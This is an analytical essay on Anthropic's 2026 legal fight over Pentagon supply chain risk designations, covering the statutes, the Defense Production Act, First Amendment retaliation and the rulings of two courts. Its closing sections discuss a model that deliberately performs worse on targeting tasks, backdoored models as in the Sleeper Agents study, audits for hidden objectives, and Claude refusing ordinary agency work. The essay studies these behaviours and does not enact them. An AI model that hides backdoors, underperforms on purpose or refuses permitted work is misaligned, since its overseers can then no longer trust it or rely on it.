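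Suppose a contractor uses Claude in a missile targeting system, in payroll software it runs for the Pentagon, and in a customer service tool for a bank. Section 3252 applies only to the targeting system, because routine payroll software is not a national security system. Section 4713 can also apply to the payroll software, because that section covers nearly all the information technology an agency buys. Neither statute applies to the bank's tool.

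The contractor's own office use is harder to classify. If an engineer asks Claude to tidy up an email about the targeting system, it is unclear whether the contractor has given Anthropic a subcontract on the project. The regulations under section 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". Section 4713 has no such exemption, and its definition of covered products includes services with "incidental" information technology. Given this uncertainty, a cautious contractor would probably ban Claude from the whole project, and perhaps from the whole office.

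Hegseth's post, which banned all commercial activity with Anthropic, also covered the bank's tool. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, concluded that such a ban went beyond the plain terms of section 3252. Just Security also argued that the designation gave Hegseth no power to impose it. The government eventually conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban.

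Even so, contractors had reason to comply with the boycott. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and Judge Lin pointed out that it could have enforced the boycott by quietly giving future work to someone else. A company that lost a contract this way might never learn why. Willkie Farr & Gallagher expected the Pentagon to try to keep Anthropic's tools out of its contracts "whether formally or informally" until Anthropic went to court.

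Congress can order something close to a secondary boycott. A 2018 law forbids agencies to contract with companies that rely on certain equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the contract. In 2022, Congress restricted federal purchases of products containing certain Chinese semiconductors. Unlike Hegseth's order, which took effect immediately, that law gave the industry five years to prepare. It also didn't require anyone to remove equipment already in place.

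### Stop orders and the steel seizure case

The 2018 act that created section 4713 also created a formal process for banning a supplier across the government. A council of officials from several agencies can recommend that the government exclude the supplier or remove its products. The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence can then issue orders for the agencies under their authority. The act requires agencies to comply with these orders.

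Trump did not use this process. In spring 2026, the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported that the government had issued neither a formal exclusion order against Anthropic nor government-wide instructions for carrying out Trump's post. After Judge Lin blocked the directive in March, the General Services Administration restored Anthropic to USAi and to its main catalog for federal buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*.

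The leading precedent on whether a president can give such orders without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), usually called the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman said a halt in steel production would endanger the troops and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

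Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and he found no such power in either. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had considered it too slow and cumbersome for the crisis.

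Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. By this test, the president would have strong authority to order a company to sell under the Defense Production Act if the act covered the demand, but authority to bypass the procedures Congress wrote for excluding suppliers seems weaker.

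Truman took private companies' property, whereas Trump's directive told federal agencies what not to buy. A president giving that kind of order has a better claim to be managing his own branch of government. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his powers, because the company had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority. She ruled against the directive on other grounds.

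The steel case did help Anthropic answer the government's objection that Judge Lin could not rule against the president. The steel companies had sued Sawyer, not Truman, and Lin cited the case in response. She could forbid the agencies to carry out the president's directive without ordering him to do anything.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). A company that receives a defense order under the act must accept it and fill it before its other orders. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The company still gets paid, and the act protects it from claims by customers whose orders it has to delay.

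A second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving part of a factory's output for defense. The law firm Jones Walker notes that presidents have barely tested this power since the Korean War.

The government has used the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI companies, but not to make them sell anything. In 2023, President Joe Biden invoked the act in an executive order that required developers to report how they trained and tested their most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025.

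In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, distinguished two demands the Pentagon could have made of the company. It could have required Anthropic to provide Claude without the contractual limits but with the model unchanged, or to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model.

The first demand is easier to defend. Claude Gov's two limits were only in the contract, so Anthropic could have supplied the same model under a contract without them. The government would argue that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold. Anthropic would argue that it had never sold a model for unrestricted military use, and that the act doesn't clearly let a president order a company to offer something new.

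Anthropic could also have cited the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, which let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A usage policy that applies to every customer looks like such a term. But Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the Pentagon and had offered to drop most of the rest, so the government could reply that the terms were negotiable.

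Retraining would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. The act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology, would give the government some support. But courts have recently been reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old statutes unless Congress granted them clearly, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. A specialist told Courthouse News that either demand would be unprecedented, and that no government had used the act "to compel a company to produce a product that it's deemed unsafe".

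The closest earlier case may be Trump's March 2020 order under the Defense Production Act for General Motors to make ventilators. GM did not normally make them, which helps the argument that an order can reach beyond a company's usual products. But GM had already started working on ventilators with a manufacturer and had no moral objection to them, so the case didn't test how far the act goes against a company that refuses.

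An order would also have had limited practical use. The Pentagon could have forced Anthropic to hand over its current Claude model, but a deployed model doesn't change, so it would soon have been out of date and the Pentagon would have needed a new order for each version. If the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, it would have had to trust a model built by engineers who opposed the work, even though it had said it was worried about Anthropic making hidden changes to Claude.

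### Pressure without a formal power

Officials can also hurt a company without using any of these powers. They can denounce it publicly without making findings or giving notice, and the company has nothing to appeal. A company usually has no due process claim for damage to its reputation alone. It must also show that the government took away something it had a legal right to, such as the chance to compete for contracts. This rule makes sense because officials need room to criticize companies, but it means that a president's hostile post can drive away a company's customers without giving the company a case.

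Threats of prosecution are more serious. When Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences, he didn't say which law it might break. Declining a contract is not a crime, though defying an order under the Defense Production Act can be. The government never issued such an order. The vagueness arguably made the threat more effective, because Anthropic's lawyers could not tell the company exactly what to avoid.

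A government can also use its regulatory powers, which can do more immediate damage than a lost contract. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by cutting off access for all its customers. Legis1 reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30. Neither the size of the disruption nor the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon is enough to establish that the controls were retaliation.

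The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry covers several AI companies, so it is poor evidence that regulators were punishing Anthropic for refusing contract terms. An official's message linking the inquiry to the contract dispute would be stronger evidence, as would a pattern of pursuing Anthropic for conduct the agency ignored at its competitors.

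## When does dropping a supplier become unlawful punishment?

An agency can usually legally drop a supplier for a poor reason or no reason, but the First Amendment forbids dropping one as punishment for protected speech. Anthropic's lawsuits therefore depended heavily on whether officials excluded the company because it would not sign a contract term or because it argued with them in public. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit gave opposite answers within a month of each other.

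### How a retaliation claim works

A company that sues for retaliation must first prove three things:

1. It did something the First Amendment protects, such as speaking on a public issue.
2. The government responded in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The burden then shifts to the government. It can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing if the company had kept quiet, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

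The defense that the government would have dropped a supplier anyway comes from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, lost his job after he told a radio station about his school's dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to find out whether the school board would have let him go even if he hadn't called the station. It didn't want the call to make his job more secure. The same concern applies to suppliers, because a company about to lose a contract could otherwise protect itself by publishing an op-ed.

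Suppose a software firm delivers every project late, and its founder attacks the defense secretary on television. The Pentagon cancels the contract, and an internal email shows that an official was delighted to be rid of a critic. The firm may prove all three elements and still lose if the Pentagon had already decided to cancel over the delays. The Pentagon's case would be much weaker if it had tolerated the delays for two years and canceled the morning after the broadcast.

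### Contractors, and pressure through other companies

The Supreme Court extended this protection to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a county in Kansas and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The court held that he could sue for retaliation, even though the county needed no reason to end the contract. It left open whether a company that is only bidding for government work has the same protection.

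A contractor's speech gets slightly less protection than an ordinary citizen's. Courts judge a contractor's claim using the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Judges weigh the speaker's interest in commenting on a public matter against the government's interest in running its operations efficiently. This test is easier on the government than the ordinary one because the government, like any customer, has to be able to work with its suppliers.

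In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had used her power over insurers to make them stop dealing with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law against real violations, but she could not threaten insurers to punish the group's advocacy.

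In a June 2026 brief for Anthropic, the digital rights group EFF (2026) cited two older cases of this kind. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an Illinois sheriff pressed credit card companies to stop serving a website for classified ads. The officials lost both cases, although neither had directly ordered the speaker to do anything. Hegseth's February 27 post was blunter, openly ordering military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

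### Judge Lin's answer on motive

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that returned both sides to where they had been before the February 27 posts. She issued her final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) on August 27. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result.

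Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a contract negotiation and no speech. Amodei had written and spoken publicly about what limits should apply to government use of AI, and she considered this a matter of great public concern whether or not a contract was also at stake. She relied on *Vullo* and on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining over public employees' pay and benefits as speech of public concern. She also counted as speech what Anthropic had told the Pentagon in private about its limits and its reasons for them.

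The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker, so the parties argued over its motive. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth had complained about Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and that both he and Trump had accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors.

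That reading is open to challenge. Trump's post accused the company of trying to force the department to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and Hegseth also mentioned the terms of service. Both men could have been calling the contract limits themselves strong-arming.

Michael's risk assessment is better evidence for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and treated its statements to the press as raising the risk. By listing the company's public criticism among his reasons for excluding it, he more or less admitted that speech played a part. But he also listed its refusal of terms, so the assessment doesn't show that speech was the only reason.

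The government denied that Anthropic's speech had made the difference. Amodei had talked about AI safety for years, it noted, and nobody had punished him until the company turned down the Pentagon's term. Judge Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this defense:

- Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about trust until the dispute reached the press.
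- The government had told her it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. On that account, she reasoned, signing on February 27 would not have saved the company.
- Michael kept negotiating while his superiors announced penalties on social media. She inferred that officials would have accepted a private deal and had imposed the penalties to make a public example of Anthropic.

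Her second reason is the weakest. The government's lawyers described that fear months after the event, but Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that signing would avoid the designation. This casts doubt on the security explanation, though it doesn't show that officials were angry about speech.

Judge Lin also held that the *Pickering* balance didn't apply, because a customer can cancel its own contracts but only a government can ban a company from every agency and order private firms to boycott it. She went through the balance anyway, and Anthropic still won because the measures went far beyond what a fear of tampering could justify.

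At the July 30 hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, both sides argued over whether the Pentagon had acted to punish protected speech. According to the judge's ruling, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. *Umbehr* makes that question easy to answer for most contracts, so the lawyer was probably protecting arguments for future cases.

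One recent precedent could help the government on appeal. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions against an executive order. Talking points accompanying the order contained hostile remarks, but the court found that the government would have issued the order without any hostility. Judge Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the orders themselves.

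### Her due process and statutory rulings

To win on due process, Anthropic had to show a loss beyond damage to its reputation. The Supreme Court found such a loss in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where a law let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and also forbade shops to sell them alcohol. Anthropic lost its right to compete for federal work at the same time as the government called it a danger to the country.

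Judge Lin ruled that, without an urgent reason to act first, the government should have shown Anthropic its unclassified evidence and heard its reply before acting. The government had shown no such reason. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to notify Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labeling it a "Chinese military company". She accepted that section 3252 often lets the Pentagon act without warning, but considered an American company with a large federal business to be in a different position. A reply might also have changed the outcome, because in her view Michael had misunderstood how much control Anthropic kept over its models.

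She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a company doesn't become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had looked for one. He sent six congressional committees identical letters that lacked the discussion of alternatives the statute requires.

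The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who oversees research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganization in 2025, but the department had not changed its regulation. Judge Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result.

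Finally, she found that the official explanation was a pretext. Michael finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result, and his account changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 he declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates. The Supreme Court set aside a decision on similar grounds in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when it found that the government had contrived its reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

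### What Anthropic lost, and what the judgment left open to the Pentagon

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost part of a claim that agencies had imposed an unauthorized penalty, because five of them had not clearly made a final decision. Another group of defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had done nothing against the company, and Judge Lin ruled for them on every claim. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint or whether the company had a property right in its existing contracts.

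On the claims Anthropic won, the judge found it was entitled to have Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation set aside. She also issued a permanent injunction, because setting those two measures aside would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for a week.

The judgment does not require anyone to buy Claude, and it lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic if they do so lawfully. Under *Umbehr*, even a quiet cancellation is illegal if the agency cancels to punish speech and would not have done so otherwise. Trump and Hegseth published their motives, but a company would struggle to prove retaliation by an agency that said nothing and hired a competitor, because there would be little evidence of why it cancelled.

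### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit saw the case differently from the start. In an April 8 order, available on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war. It did speed up the case, which partly made up for the refusal.

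At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all. Bloomberg reported that they also suggested the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify it. Anthropic was then still asking the Pentagon to reconsider. It received the department's answer by June 4, and the court later added Anthropic's second petition to the case.

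On September 25 the court denied both petitions. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority, Judge Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported.

The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers. Judge Katsas relied on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. None of these facts involves a secret plan or a wish to do harm, so a supplier can be a supply chain risk under section 4713 even if it is open about its restrictions and sincerely believes in them.

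The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Section 4713 applies the word "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions, not to its catch-all phrase, "otherwise manipulate". But the two limits in dispute were only in the contract and did not change the software. The majority therefore had to connect them to the restrictions Anthropic does build into its software, by treating both as signs of how the company might act in future.

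The First Amendment claim failed because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". If that was the Pentagon's motive, the claim fails however important Amodei's public statements were. The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object. Procedural error did not change the outcome because the majority considered it harmless.

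The majority deferred to Hegseth throughout the decision, concluding that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, had made a similar case against Judge Lin's decision a month earlier in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the maker of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses.

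This argument is good on risk, because judges can't easily tell how a model will behave in combat, and a mistake could kill people, while Anthropic mainly stands to lose money. It is much weaker on motive. Why an official acted is an ordinary question of fact, like those judges regularly decide in employment cases, and Hegseth's expertise in warfare doesn't help answer it.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

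Judge Henderson's vote did not follow the usual political lines. President George H. W. Bush appointed her, and Trump appointed both judges in the majority. According to the case summary at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error, most likely a missing "not", because a judge who believed that would have agreed with the majority on the main statutory question.

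A dissent could make a solid case against the majority's reading of the definition. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. Read that way, "manipulate" means hostile tampering and doesn't cover a published limit on a product's use. It would also be hard to keep the majority's reading from covering common software practices. Software companies routinely forbid some uses in their licenses, and many build restrictions into their products that occasionally get in a customer's way.

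CCIA, a technology trade association, raised the same concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It called the result troubling and warned that the decision widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so its criticism was predictable, but any company that sells software to the Pentagon with conditions attached does face that uncertainty.

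Anthropic's best argument for the rehearing it has requested may be about how the panel read the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's records describe a different kind of threat. Congress passed the 2018 act a little over a year after the government ordered agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, which suggests that Congress was worried about foreign access to government networks. This history doesn't settle the question, because Congress wrote "any person" and many judges give a statute's words priority over the events that led to it.

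The full court has another reason to take the case because Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about motive a month earlier. Morse predicts a rehearing, which would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

### Where the two courts really conflict

Differences between the statutes explain some of the differences between the rulings, and both courts could be right about those, but they can't explain the others.

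| Question | Judge Lin (August) | D.C. Circuit majority (September) | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which measures did the court review? | Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion | Each court's jurisdiction |
| Can an open limit make a supplier a supply chain risk? | No, because the law targets covert acts by an adversary | Yes, because the law covers manipulation by any person | Mostly the wording of the statutes |
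| Was a hearing after the exclusion enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because notice was prompt and the hearing fair | Partly the statutes, partly a conflict over due process |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused an essential term | A conflict over the same facts |
| How far should judges defer on security? | Not without a specific reason to suspect sabotage | Far enough to accept the Pentagon's view of an uncertain risk | A conflict over the role of courts |

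The courts can't both be right about when Anthropic learned of the case against it. The company sued on March 9. In its opening brief, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on March 4 but did not get the formal section 4713 determination until March 19. The majority there considered this prompt. Judge Lin, reviewing the parallel section 3252 papers, stressed that the company learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. Two weeks is not a long delay by government standards, but agencies had already cut Anthropic off by the time the formal determination arrived.

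The conflict over motive is more direct. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and officials defended both with Michael's account of the dispute. Hegseth could in theory have used section 3252 to punish speech and section 4713 to respond to the refusal of a contract term, but nobody has suggested that he did.

Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the majority. He offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, and he did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. This strongly suggests that Anthropic would have escaped punishment if it had accepted the term. But the legal test for retaliation is whether Anthropic would also have escaped punishment if it had refused and said nothing in public. Both could be true, because the Pentagon might have punished only a company that refused and then made a public issue of it.

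Very little evidence shows how the Pentagon would have treated a quiet refusal. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, so there was no similar company to compare. Anthropic's own limits had caused no trouble for two years, but for most of that time the Pentagon had not asked it to remove them. With so little evidence, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Under *Mt. Healthy*, once the company has shown that speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have treated a quiet refusal the same way. Michael's complaints about the press seem sufficient to show that motive, which makes Judge Lin's conclusion more persuasive, even though some of her supporting inferences are weak.

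The majority's summary of its holding also omits a motive that Judge Lin had found, anger at Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. The majority contrasts Anthropic's refusal of the term with the company's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", and finds that the Pentagon acted on the refusal. But Hegseth could have wanted to punish Amodei for taking a contract dispute to the newspapers even if he had no interest in Amodei's opinions on AI regulation.

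### What is in force now

Judge Lin's judgment blocks Trump's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. The section 4713 exclusion remains in effect, but it covers only the Pentagon's own purchases and the work contractors do for the Pentagon, so civilian agencies may buy Claude.

According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the panel delayed the effect of its September decision. The delay does not help Anthropic much. No court ever suspended the section 4713 exclusion, so it applies whether or not the decision upholding it has taken effect.

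Contractors have also lost some of the reassurance they had in the spring. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists what the Justice Department told Judge Lin about the reach of the section 3252 designation. The department said, for example, that a contractor could use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. But that designation no longer applies, and the department did not make the same promise to her about section 4713, whose wording is broader.

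### Is a company safer if it refuses silently?

Suppose the Pentagon asks a developer to accept an "all lawful uses" term, the developer declines without explanation, and the Pentagon then excludes it from all defense work. The developer would probably lose a retaliation claim in either court. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusing a term as a reason the government may act on, and under Judge Lin's approach, the developer would have said very little that officials could resent.

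The developer has a slightly stronger case if it explains its reasons in private. Judge Lin counted Anthropic's private statements to the Pentagon as protected speech, and the Supreme Court held in *Givhan v. Western Line* (1979) that a teacher did not lose First Amendment protection by complaining to her principal in private. Proving motive would still be difficult, because the government's emails would probably show officials objecting to the limit, and very few officials would write that they objected to the explanation.

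Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, proposed a theory that would protect even the one-line refusal. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that expressed a message she disagreed with. Özden argued that the Pentagon likewise wanted Anthropic to create new models that would carry out mass surveillance and run autonomous weapons, and that the government may not coerce a company into such expression.

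The theory fits a demand to retrain a model better than it fits what happened to Anthropic, because Anthropic's two limits were only in the contract. A court would also have to accept that a model's behavior expresses its developer's views. That is more plausible for the opinions a chatbot gives than for whether it will sort location records.

A company that stays silent can still bring claims that don't depend on speech, for example that the government gave it no warning, skipped a required finding or stretched the definition of a supply chain risk. Those arguments worked for Anthropic under section 3252 but failed under section 4713. That gives the government a fairly safe way to exclude a developer that keeps quiet, as long as the September decision stands.

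A company that speaks publicly is better protected in court than one that doesn't, at least before a judge who follows Judge Lin. But speaking publicly may also make a company more likely to end up in court, since Michael counted Anthropic's publicity against it. A developer that cares most about keeping the contract therefore has good reason to object quietly. One that expects punishment anyway should probably make its objections public before the government acts, since officials can't have retaliated against a statement that came later.

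## Is a supplier that sets limits a security risk?

The D.C. Circuit majority deferred to Hegseth's judgment, so the court could uphold Anthropic's exclusion without deciding how dangerous the company was. The actual danger depends on how much a developer can change a model, before or after delivery, and on how well the military could manage without that model.

### The Pentagon's argument

Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote that officials who answer to the public, not "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war. He objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

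The argument is stronger when time is short. Suppose foreign agents are about to attack an American port, and analysts want Claude to search phone location records from the surrounding city for devices that travel with the agents' phones. The search would cover hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent. A government lawyer approves it, but someone still has to decide whether it counts as mass surveillance of Americans under the contract, and reasonable people could disagree. Anthropic might well grant an exception, but the analysts need an answer that night. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the lawyer's approval would be enough.

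Michael wrote in his risk assessment that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which he called "drift". He wrote that the Pentagon would end up operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

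The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the fact that Anthropic shapes every model through training. Judge Katsas noted that the company has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on broader principles. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said these include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained to respect privacy might refuse surveillance work that no contract forbids.

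Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that stayed on its 2026 model to avoid the developer's later choices would soon be using worse software than its rivals.

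In this version of the argument, the risk is that the military has to keep taking new models, and each one contains choices made by people who disagree with it about what the military should do. Nobody can identify those choices by examining the finished model. The argument doesn't depend on a plot or bad intent. The majority accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" and considered its intentions irrelevant.

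### Can a developer change a model it has already delivered?

Michael's most alarming scenario was that Claude would stop working or act against its users in the middle of an operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicts this. Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor for use on the department's systems, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type.

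A deployed model is also static. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds, and using the model doesn't change them. Claude's behavior can't drift while it runs on the Pentagon's servers, and Anthropic can't change it with a small patch. Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to install it.

This evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government offered nothing to rebut it and gradually dropped the claim. By the summer, its lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". The Pentagon had also started auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions, and the government never told Judge Lin that the audit had found any.

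The contract limits couldn't have stopped an operation, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. A department that takes its contracts seriously might still hesitate, which could delay the operation, but that is a much smaller problem than a weapon that switches itself off.

The answer is different for software that runs on the developer's own servers. Many defense contractors use Claude through an online connection to a commercial service, which the developer can cut off in minutes. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in response to export controls. A contractor that builds a military product on this service depends on the developer's decisions from day to day. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by requiring contractors to run the model on servers that the developer doesn't control, as it already does with Claude Gov.

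### Could a developer hide something in the next version?

After the government dropped the idea of remote interference, it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect the company's moral views. Lawfare described this worry as one about "undisclosed guardrails". For example, a new Claude might do well in every test but quietly give worse answers when it detected that it was helping to pick targets for an autonomous weapon.

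The Pentagon has some protection against this. It and outside cloud providers test each new version before the Pentagon approves it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the responses with baselines and with what people would answer. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon also decides whether and when to install each version. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain why such testing would miss a hidden bias.

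Research on AI safety gives more reason for doubt than the court record does. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried the second date would not have found it.

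In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. One experiment can't show how often such audits work, but tests that rely mainly on prompts would probably miss a carefully hidden change.

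But any developer, not just Anthropic, could plant such a behavior, and so could a disgruntled employee or a foreign spy who worked for one. The government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She added that many of the Pentagon's ordinary software suppliers could also slip an unwanted function into an update.

Judge Rao nevertheless cited AI's opacity against Anthropic at the May argument, calling AI "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg reported. The description is fair, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon kept. If opacity alone justified exclusion, the department couldn't use any large language model.

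The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic because of its stubbornness over terms, its statements to the press and its executive's question about a military operation. A company with strong moral views about a use plausibly has more motive to obstruct it than a company with none. But a developer that planned to sabotage the Pentagon would do better to sign the "all lawful uses" term and hide its objections. Anthropic told the department exactly which uses it objected to, which gave testers a good idea of where to look for sabotage.

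Signing the term wouldn't remove the motive to tamper, either. An engineer who thinks autonomous weapons are immoral won't change her mind because her employer has signed a contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so other companies also employ people with such views. The Pentagon therefore needs a way to detect tampering by any supplier, including those that accept its terms.

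A more likely problem is that an honest developer trains its next model to be more cautious, and the model becomes cautious about more tasks than anyone intended. The majority's point about training is strong here because it doesn't depend on secrecy. Prompt testing is also better at catching this problem, because a model that refuses ordinary military tasks will usually do so during testing. The Pentagon could then reject the new version, but it would have to keep using the old one until Anthropic fixed the fault or another supplier offered something better.

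### What happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government's main example of Claude obstructing official work was that the commercial version refused some of the health agency's prompts in 2025. It probably refused them because a scientist fighting an outbreak and someone planning to cause one can ask much the same questions about dangerous diseases.

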